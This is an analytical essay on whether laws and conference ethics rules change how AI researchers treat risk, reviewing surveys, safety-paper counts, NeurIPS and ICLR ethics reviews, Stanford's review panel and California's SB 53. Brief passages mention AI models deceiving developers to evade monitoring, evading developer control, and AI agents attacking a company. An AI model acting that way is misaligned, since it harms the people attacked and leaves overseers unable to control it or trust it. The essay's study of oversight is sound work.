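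The agreement among the four safety results is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lee and colleagues compared every message with the same control group of 241 people. If those people happened to give safety unusually low ratings, all four messages would appear to raise the ratings.

### Did the managers think about risk?

Lee and colleagues concluded that regulation makes firms "think", which is very close to what supporters of AI safety bills claim about researchers. Their evidence was mostly about budgets. Managers who read about the general bill, their own regulator or existing law moved two to three percentage points of their AI budget into strategy, which averaged about 15 per cent of the budget. They took the money mainly from training current employees to use AI and buying AI software. Managers who read about existing law or the privacy law also planned to hire more managers.

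However, spending on strategy is a poor measure of how much people think about risk. Cuéllar and colleagues describe this spending as covering "ethical issues", but in the earlier draft the budget category is AI strategy that fits the company's overall business strategy. A firm could use that money to look for hazards, or to pay for lawyers and market research. Cutting training might make AI less safe, because employees who don't understand a system are less likely to notice its mistakes.

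The transport managers' answers also raise doubts about why the messages had an effect. These managers read that their regulator favored voluntary guidance and fewer barriers, yet the importance they gave to safety rose by 0.57, compared with 0.31 for the healthcare managers, who read about approval before sale. The transport group was small and its confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 1.00, so the difference between the industries may be due to chance. But a threat of stricter rules can't easily explain why the transport managers' rating rose at all. Reading the name of a safety agency may have been enough to make them think of accidents, and that change in attention could fade within the hour.

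Of the four messages, the one about the general bill comes closest to testing the strong form of the claim, since Congress never passed the bill. But the researchers wrote it, like most of the messages, as if firms would have to act in 2020. Managers may have believed they would soon have to comply, in which case the message tested the effect of a regulatory threat. None of the managers heard people argue for and against the bill, as AI researchers did in California in 2024.

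The experiment showed one sign of a backfire. Retail managers who read about the general bill rated privacy as less important than those in the control group did, by 0.25 (0.01 to 0.49). Lee and colleagues accept that this may be an anomaly, and it probably is, because they tested many combinations of message, industry and issue. They also suggest that managers may worry less once they know what the rules require. If so, a clear law could reduce concern by making a danger seem like somebody else's responsibility.

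The experiment has more basic limits. The managers took about seven minutes to complete the survey and reported their intentions right after reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether their views lasted or their behavior changed. They may also have guessed the answers the researchers expected. Concern about safety rose mainly in firms with annual revenue below $10 million, so the result may not apply to frontier developers, which are far larger.

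Most importantly, these managers buy AI rather than build it. A retailer who becomes worried about an AI product can choose not to buy it. For an AI researcher, the equivalent would be to stop working on the system they are paid to build, so the same message might lead them to dismiss the danger.

### Concern without support for regulation

In a related experiment, reported in *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Weisstanner and van Kersbergen (2025) gave some managers of Danish firms information about AI's economic consequences and its regulation. This partly increased the concern firms expressed about AI, but it did not significantly change which policies they supported. Because the managers received both kinds of information, the increase can't be attributed to the information about regulation alone.

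The Danish firms with the most experience of AI were more likely to express concern about it, and also more likely to oppose regulating it. Weisstanner and van Kersbergen call this paradoxical, but someone who knows a technology well may see its dangers clearly and still expect a regulator to handle them badly. Similarly, a researcher who signed a letter against SB 1047 may have been as worried about AI as one who signed a letter in favour, so counting a bill's supporters and opponents is a poor way to measure concern about risk.

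### Researchers' support for safety research since 2016

There is no comparable experiment on AI researchers, but there are repeated surveys. AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, asked people who publish at leading AI conferences whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now. In 2016, about half said it should. The share was 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the same question to a similar group in 2019, and 68 per cent said it should.

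Almost all of the increase therefore came between 2016 and 2019, before the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and well before SB 1047. These bills did not cause it, because they came later. Researchers had other reasons to reconsider in those years, including rapid technical progress, influential papers on safety problems, and public scandals over biased or invasive uses of AI.

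Later events may have affected attitudes even though the line is flat after 2019, because the question asks about priority compared with the present, which was changing. If there was more safety research in 2023 than in 2022 and just as many researchers still wanted more, their idea of the right amount had probably gone up. Each survey also sampled different people from a quickly growing field. Someone who entered AI in 2021 because of an interest in safety could raise the average without anyone changing their mind.

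It is also hard to tell from the answers which dangers people had in mind, because AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include work on making AI systems easier to interpret. A researcher could want more of such work because it would help doctors trust a diagnostic tool, without ever having thought about a catastrophe.

### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the University College London survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of the number invited. Researchers who care about the social effects of AI were probably more likely to reply.

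When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team read the answers and sorted them into categories. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and 4.0 per cent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act according to human values and stay under human control. More people named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) or the loss of jobs (7.1 per cent).

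O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, and that public debate gives too much attention to existential risk. The survey is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but the size of the figure depends partly on the categories. The team counted advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately. Adding these to existential risk and alignment gives up to 12 per cent, more than any single category, although the true total is lower if the team put some answers in more than one. Grouping the other worries would enlarge them too, as nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of harmful, mistaken or excessive use.

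The 3.4 per cent figure does not measure how many researchers shared the concerns behind SB 1047. The bill also covered AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the team would probably have counted researchers with those fears under malicious use.

Other answers suggest that many researchers accepted part of the bill's reasoning. Two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, and nearly all thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. But 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Regulation was the main worry of 4.0 per cent, the same share that named alignment and control. The complaints about regulation ranged from too little to too much.

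Researchers' worries also varied with what they expected AI to become. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most tasks, is inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Those who doubted it was inevitable were much more likely to worry about hype (10 per cent against 2 per cent). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that debating a bill may do little to raise concern about catastrophe among researchers who think artificial general intelligence will never exist. A demonstration of what a new model can do might affect them more.

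The survey is less informative about the people SB 1047 would have affected most. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and only a quarter of those who gave a country worked in the United States. Researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Even if the debate had changed many minds at the largest Californian laboratories, the worldwide totals would hardly have changed.

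### The dispute over wording

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, AI Impacts asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

O’Donovan and colleagues argue that this design undermines the survey's value. In their view, asking AI researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, although expertise in building a system does not make someone good at predicting its effects on society. They also argue that a number hides how unsure the person is, and that the question imposes one idea of risk on people who may have others. They point out that the organisation behind the survey has a particular interest in existential risk.

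The 2023 results partly support the critics. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers different wordings of the question. The median answer was 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, but 10 per cent when the question covered only cases in which humans could not control the AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so at least some of the answers were reactions to the wording and not settled estimates.

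There are also good arguments for asking researchers directly about extinction, as the AI Impacts survey did. Katja Grace, who led the survey, has published a reply about its methods. A question about researchers' single greatest worry can't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher might believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and still write "misinformation", because it is happening now and they can do something about it. The University College London survey would count that person as unconcerned about extinction. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked how much concern various other scenarios deserved, and more than half of the respondents thought that false information, authoritarian control and growing inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

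The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. Many researchers seem to consider an AI catastrophe possible, but few think of it first, and most do not judge it the most important risk. The 2023 and 2024 figures do not show that concern fell while California was debating SB 1047, because the questions were too different to compare.

Other surveys also show that researchers take risk in general seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, about 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, roughly twice the share among the public.

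The Pew Research Center found that AI experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. It surveyed 1,013 experts between August and October 2024, so some may have answered before Newsom's veto and others after it. Comparing the early and late answers would be a rough test of the veto's effect, but not of the effect of the months of debate before it.

### The growth in safety papers

Published research is a better guide to what researchers do than opinion surveys are, because a paper takes months of work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted the AI safety papers among the 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 (34 of 6,946) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (1,282 of 20,160).

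The number of safety papers rose about 38-fold. The conferences accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and safety's share of them rose 13-fold. If that share had stayed at its 2020 level, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025. The other 1,183 reflect a shift in what the conferences publish.

The table sets the count beside some events that could have influenced it.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers | Products and funding | Laws and bills |
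|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | OpenAI releases GPT-3 (June) | – |
| 2021–2022 | 126 | 0.7% | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November 2022) | European Commission proposes the AI Act (April 2021) |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | Britain announces £100 million for an AI taskforce (April); OpenAI offers $10 million in safety grants (December) | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act (December) |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | Britain announces £8.5 million in safety grants (May) | Wiener introduces SB 1047 (February); the AI Act enters into force (August); Newsom vetoes SB 1047 (September) |
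| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | Britain starts a £15 million fund for alignment research (July) | Newsom signs SB 53 (September) |

The largest proportional rise in safety papers came between 2023 and 2024, when their number more than tripled. SB 1047 can explain very little of this rise. Three of the four machine-learning conferences in the count had closed their 2024 submissions before Wiener introduced the bill. The fourth, NeurIPS, closed in May, when few people outside California had heard of the bill. ChatGPT's release fits the timing better, because 2024 was the first year in which nearly all the accepted papers could have come from projects that began after it.

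The papers' subjects also suggest that new products were a major cause. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025, most were about attacking or constraining language models, for example by finding prompts that make a chatbot give harmful answers. Silva links this shift to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers a widely used product to test.

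By contrast, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years were mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, detecting when they deceive, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. These subjects are close to the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address. Companies and research groups publish much of their work on them outside the ten conferences, so the true total is larger, but most of the growth at the conferences was in other subjects.

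Some of the growth may also come from how Silva defined safety. A language model sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts, following written rules. Under those rules, work on protecting an image classifier from malicious inputs counted as reliability, but work on protecting a large language model from them counted as safety. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, some of them would have started to be counted under safety while doing much the same work. The rules were narrow in other respects, and two other researchers who used a broader definition classed many more papers as safety. The increase is too large for definitions to explain all of it, but the exact 13-fold figure depends on them.

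Research on AI ethics, which includes discrimination and privacy, is a useful comparison for safety research. Legislators in Europe and the United States gave these subjects much attention between 2020 and 2025, yet their share of papers stayed between about 5 and 7 per cent. If lawmaking strongly influenced what researchers study, ethics research should have grown faster. The comparison is imperfect, because safety research also attracted new money and chatbots made it easier to do.

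Legislation may still have contributed to the growth in safety papers. Some of the funding came from governments, and politicians' interest may have convinced students that safety was a promising career. A large share of the 2025 papers also came from work done during or after the fight over SB 1047. But products, funding and bills all arrived within about three years, and a yearly count can't separate their effects. The conferences also tried to influence authors directly. In 2020 NeurIPS, the largest of the ten, began requiring authors to write about the harm their research might do.

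## Conference rules that asked AI researchers to write about harm

NeurIPS has authority over researchers, though no legal power, because it decides which papers to publish, and a paper there can help its authors get a job or a grant. Its rules, and similar ones at other conferences, have produced the best record of what AI researchers do when an authority tells them to consider the consequences of their work. Most of their written responses are public, so outsiders can count and compare them.

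### The 2020 requirement

The conference's call for papers told authors to describe the "potential broader impact of their work" and to discuss both good and bad outcomes, as quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. Each paper therefore needed an impact statement on the work's possible effects on society. The statement did not count toward the page limit, and authors could write that the question did not apply if their work was very theoretical.

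The NeurIPS organisers did not reject papers solely for a poor impact statement, but technical reviewers could flag papers that raised ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*).

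Most authors complied, but their statements were short. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers and judged that 90 per cent made some attempt to answer. The rest effectively opted out, as did a quarter of theory papers but only 2 per cent of applications papers. Statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. On average, each used 4.6 words for good effects and 3.6 for bad ones, though this is a crude measure of how authors weighed the two.

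The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest one, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was more than 4,300 words. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on misuse, fairness and similar questions. The conference required far less, so its rule probably doesn't explain the length.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers about the rule, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those 37 had spent less than two hours on the statement. More than three-quarters believed it had played no part in the conference's decision, and almost 90 per cent thought it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise, including one who said it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

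The percentages are rough, because NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions that year and people who felt strongly about the rule were probably more likely to answer. The replies may still explain why so many statements were short. An author who expects nobody to read a passage has little reason to spend a day on it. Two hours is a tiny part of the months a paper takes, though it may be longer than some authors had ever spent on the question.

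### What happened when statements became optional

In 2021, new organisers dropped the requirement, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors instead filled in a checklist that asked, among other things, whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. NeurIPS encouraged this discussion but did not reject papers for omitting it. It also published ethics guidelines and expanded its ethics reviews.

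This change was a natural experiment, an outside event that lets researchers compare behaviour under different rules. If writing a statement in 2020 had persuaded most authors that it was worthwhile, most papers should still have had one in 2021. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, found statements in 768 of the 2,334 papers accepted in 2021, or 32.9 per cent. Those in the main text had a median length of 113 words, compared with 136 for the 2020 statements.

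Liu and colleagues found the statements by searching for phrases such as "societal impact", so they could have missed statements that used other words. They read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without such a phrase and found no discussion of social effects. If 22 per cent of the 1,566 had contained one, a sample of twelve would have included none of them about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Counting that 22 per cent would raise the share to about 48 per cent, still far below the 90 per cent of the year before.

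The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because the organisers changed several things at once. Discussion of harm now counted toward the page limit, although authors received an extra page for this and other new material. The checklist also let authors think about harm, tick "no" and write nothing, so attention to harm may have fallen less than the number of statements did. Liu and colleagues did not count statements in papers from 2019, before the rule. If hardly anyone wrote them then, a third of authors doing so voluntarily in 2021 would be a substantial lasting effect.

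*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast between two music technology conferences. ISMIR offered an optional extra page for ethics in 2024, but only 37 of 133 papers included one, and 29 of these discussed possible ethical effects of the work. NIME requires an ethics statement, and 49 of 50 papers on AI had one, but most were a single paragraph that closely followed the conference's instructions.

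NIME asked authors about funding, conflicts of interest and participants' consent, and its instructions hardly mentioned later harm. Authors who wrote only about funding and consent had therefore answered the question, even though their statements look like a formality. The wording of a rule matters as well as whether it is compulsory.

### What authors wrote about harm

Liu and colleagues also read a random sample of 231 statements from 2021. Only 26 (11 per cent) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five (2.2 per cent) carried one out. In one of the five, the authors worried about the energy needed to train large models and offered their own faster algorithm as a remedy. Researchers look for faster algorithms anyway, so concern for the environment may not have been the reason for the work.

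Some proposals were too vague to follow. In one paper, researchers warned that somebody could use their algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. They proposed that people make sure nobody used it in a way that might harm society.

More often, authors attributed the danger to other people. In 14 per cent of the statements they blamed malicious users, and in 18 per cent they warned about uses they had not designed the method for. Others left the problem to practitioners or to future research. Some argued that their paper added no harm beyond what was already common in their field. In eighteen statements, authors said that theoretical work had no harmful effects on society.

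Liu and colleagues suggest that writing such statements may strengthen researchers' belief that they are not responsible for what follows. If so, a rule meant to make people consider harm would instead give them practice at explaining it away. However, Liu and colleagues studied only what authors wrote and did not ask what they had believed beforehand. Some of these authors also had reason to disclaim responsibility, since someone who proves a theorem about sorting data into groups has little control over who later uses it to sort people.

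Authors responded more readily when a reviewer pressed them on a specific problem. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 NeurIPS papers from 2021. The papers' authors replied to 56 of the reviews and accepted at least some of the suggestions each time. One team promised to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures that its creators had withdrawn. The team said it had chosen the collection only because an earlier paper had used it.

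Replacing a dataset changes research practice, but most reviewers asked for less. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding material to the paper, such as a longer discussion or more documentation, while only 6 per cent recommended removing anything. Authors replied while the conference was still deciding whether to accept their papers, and nobody checked whether they made the changes they had promised unless acceptance was conditional on them.

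### What authors did after a rejection

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such promises last. They studied ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, because it publishes every submission and review, even for rejected papers. ICLR reviewers can raise an ethics flag to request an ethical review of a paper.

The team collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found flags on 2,498 of them. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of these under different titles or with different co-authors, compared the likely matches by hand, and identified 446 resubmissions. For each one, they checked whether the authors had changed the part of the research that had worried the reviewer.

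| What authors changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as the discussion of limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In 76 cases, or 17 per cent, the authors had therefore changed their methods or procedures. Some removed details that could identify people or added safety tests, and others obtained consent or changed who could use their data. In the other 370 cases, the flagged research stayed the same.

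To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it. Once a paper was rejected, its authors often dropped those concessions from the next version. The original reviewers no longer had influence, and the reviewers at the next conference might never learn of the concern.

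Authors had little to gain from keeping the changes. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical problem, while the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who emphasised ethics scored the paper higher than those who did not raise the problem, so fixing it would have done little to get that paper accepted elsewhere.

The dropped concessions suggest that many authors were responding to the reviewers' power and had not changed their minds. A researcher who had come to see a privacy problem as serious would still have had reason to fix it after the rejection. But some authors may have conceded a point only to be polite, without ever believing the criticism was correct. In several replies, they treated the concern as a dispute over the customs of different disciplines.

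Nishi and colleagues invited an author of each of the 25 papers to an interview, but only three accepted. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers". Another compared it to a coin flip and had rewritten the introduction and abstract while leaving the methods and results essentially unchanged. The third called it an editorial process, although that author's team had also recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. Three interviews are too few to show how common each view is.

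The figure of 17 per cent may be too low, because the study misses projects that authors abandoned. Nishi and colleagues found no later version of 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers, and some of those authors may have given up because of the flag. If 100 of them did, the share who changed their research would rise from 17 to 32 per cent. Many others may not have published a new version yet, since 1,100 of the flags date from 2026. The study also leaves out researchers who avoided a risky project because they expected a flag. Some flags were probably unnecessary, because in six of the 25 histories the authors already followed a relevant practice before the review.

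The figure could also be too high, because authors revise their methods for many reasons and the team had no comparison group of similar papers without flags. The team also did not measure how often authors ignore technical criticism after a rejection. If authors drop technical concessions just as often, the problem is with peer review generally, and the results are weak evidence about researchers' attitudes to harm.

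### Stanford's review before the money arrives

By the time reviewers read a paper, its authors have usually collected their data and run most of their experiments, so a serious change could mean starting again. Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences consider ethical questions earlier, and that authors confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper.

Since 2020, Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has examined proposals for AI research before the university releases grant money. American universities also have institutional review boards to protect people who take part in research, but under federal rules these boards are not supposed to consider the long-term effects of applying the results. A board would therefore ask whether volunteers had agreed to let a system record their faces, but not whether a government might later use the system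 to track dissidents.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR* how they designed and ran the review. Applicants first write about the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue it was unlikely. At least two panel members from different fields read each proposal, and the panel can ask for a further response before it recommends releasing the money.

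In its first year, the panel reviewed six large projects and 35 small ones. It asked for further responses from the applicants behind all of the large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41 projects. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the small projects. Of the 23 who replied, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their research. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 37 to 77 per cent. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, which surprised Bernstein, who had expected complaints about red tape, according to Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

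Interviews with 16 of the researchers clarify what "influenced" meant. Four named a concrete change. For instance, an engineering team studying well-being in buildings moved toward making privacy its main research question. Six more expected the review to shape their projects later, and five saw no effect on their design. The last said the panel's advice might have changed the project if it had not concerned data the team had already collected.

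That last case is direct evidence that timing matters. Another researcher recalled that the Stanford team had set aside two hours to think up harmful uses of its technology, so as not to be "embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms". Many NeurIPS authors may have spent almost as long on their statements, but they had already finished the research, while the Stanford team could still change its plans.

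The figures are weaker evidence. Stanford's 58 per cent is what researchers said about themselves, while the 17 per cent at ICLR is what outsiders found by comparing papers, so the two should not be compared. Four of the 16 Stanford interviewees, or 25 per cent, could name a change, which is a closer match to the ICLR figure. With so few people, 25 per cent is not clearly different from 17 per cent.

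Besides its timing, Stanford's review differs from a conference's because the panel influences whether researchers get their money and gives them expert advice. A British experiment suggests that asking early is not enough. Prunkl and colleagues report that a public research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their proposed work, including risks to society. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.

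Bernstein and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure researchers' attitudes before the review, and that a few people had applied for the grants partly because of it. They note that the evaluation took place too early to show whether researchers kept their commitments once they had the money.

The review has continued to grow. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reported in a letter to the National Science Foundation, an American government funder, that the review had involved more than 250 researchers and over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. One proposal was for an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the examples in the application form, the researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to monitor how people used the tool, but the panel wanted stronger safeguards. The researchers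 consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for more help. The panel then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

This is the clearest example in these studies of a rule that led AI researchers to notice a severe danger and act on it. The review's organisers chose to publicise it, and the letter does not report how many other projects had the same outcome.

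### The case for giving such rules time

Defenders of impact statements can accept that most are short and few lead to immediate changes, because they hope for a slower effect. Prunkl and colleagues argue that regular practice could eventually get researchers used to considering the effects of their work and choosing their projects accordingly. Ashurst and colleagues add that one year is too short a trial, since good guidance takes time to develop. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92 per cent of respondents said example statements would have helped them, but very few existed in 2020. NeurIPS dropped the requirement before researchers could learn from one another's attempts.

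Even a weak statement can make a harm easier to discuss, because once authors have written down a problem, a reviewer can ask why they have not done more about it. One 2021 NeurIPS paper admitted that its method needed a great deal of data but added, in effect, that every other method did too. An ethics reviewer called this an important first step but said it did not settle the matter. Without the admission, the reviewer would first have had to establish that there was a problem.

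There are some signs that the norm has spread. *Atomist or holist*, an article on AI ethics, reports that CVPR, a large computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and strongly encouraged authors to discuss the consequences of their work. NeurIPS still asks about good and bad effects on its checklist. *HELICS*, a paper on generating artificial human genomes, mentions possible misuse and incomplete privacy protection in its checklist answers.

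ICLR reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Part of the increase came from the conference's growth. But most reviewers are AI researchers, so researchers may also be getting into the habit of looking for harm in other people's work, even if they seldom change their own.

Critics think badly designed rules could make researchers take ethics less seriously. Barnett and colleagues argue that the NeurIPS checklist is long and tedious and makes ethics look like bureaucracy, and they want conferences to require a separate page instead. Prunkl and colleagues, who support impact statements in principle, warn that researchers may come to see ethics as a formality to complete after the real work is done. The growth in safety papers since 2020 has too many possible causes to settle the argument. A better test would be to examine how people who wrote their first impact statements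 as doctoral students in 2020 choose projects now that some lead their own research groups.

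## AI safety laws in force and bills pending, 2025 to 2026

Legislators can fine companies and protect employees who complain about them, which conference organisers can't do. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of the most capable AI models. It is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which was vetoed.

If the weak form of the claim is right, staff at the companies the law covers should have begun to treat risk differently in 2026. Companies published new policies that year, and hundreds of their employees spoke publicly about danger. But models also became much more capable, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked another company. Any of these could have changed how staff thought.

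### What SB 53 requires of AI companies

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies may qualify, since few publish how much computing power they use.

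Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They also have to send quarterly summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. Before releasing a new model, every frontier developer has to publish a report on the model's features and risks. Every frontier developer must also tell the office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most violations can cost up to $1 million each.

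The binding framework is probably the part of SB 53 most likely to affect ordinary staff. A researcher who notices that a company has skipped a promised safety test can now report a breach of state law, whereas before 2026 they could complain only of a broken promise. This gives staff a reason to read the framework and compare it with what they see at work.

The duty to report incidents applies to far fewer events. Most count only if they cause death or injury, or if someone gains access to a model's weights and causes injury or loss of property. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute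 in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

### Whom the law protects

Even before SB 53, California barred employers from punishing employees who report illegal conduct. Because SB 53 makes safety frameworks binding, that protection now covers employees who report that a company ignored its framework or hid a critical safety incident. SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger when the company has broken no law, but only "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The table follows the Institute for Law & AI's reading of the law.

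| Who reports | Protection for reporting a breach of the law | Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes | Yes |
| Any other employee | Yes | No |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | No, unless a court treats them as a covered employee |
| Outside evaluator | No | No |

Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. An engineer who trains models and finds something alarming would have to guess whether they are covered.

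Early drafts of California's AI law also protected contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to attack models and find weaknesses, so they are among the people most likely to discover a danger.

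Even covered employees face a difficult judgement, because they need reasonable cause to believe that a danger could pass the threshold for catastrophic risk. The institute observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for punishing a whistleblower, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. But the worker can also sue for damages, and the law makes retaliation easier to prove in such a suit.

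As SB 1047 would have done, the law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must also inform the board every quarter. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes such channels as "cultural governance", meant to bring out early warnings from the people who work closest to the technology. However, an employee who uses the channel in good faith can still lack protection if the company identifies them and a court finds they had no reasonable cause for concern.

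### What legislators left out

SB 53 has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model and does not require independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that legislators also dropped the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

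The Stanford Law School analysis *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law produces only "disclosure of intentions". A company can satisfy much of it by publishing its plans, and no outsider has to check whether its researchers follow them. This is a serious objection if the law is meant to change practice, but it underrates the ban on false statements and the duty to follow a published framework, which both concern what companies do.

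Defenders of the law think legislators don't yet know enough to set detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. New York's general whistleblower law was already broader than California's. The Institute for Law & AI explains that it covers contractors as well as employees and protects people who report a significant danger to even one person.

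### A European rule about risk culture

The European Union has gone further and tried to write safety culture into a rule. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.3 of its safety and security chapter commits companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people in charge of severe risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them.

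The measure gives examples of a healthy culture at a company. Leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and employees can challenge decisions about risk. People who assess models have the independence and incentives to do so without bias. Staff report in anonymous surveys that they understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. They use internal channels to raise concerns, and managers act on what they hear. The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't punish anyone who gives the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about severe risks.

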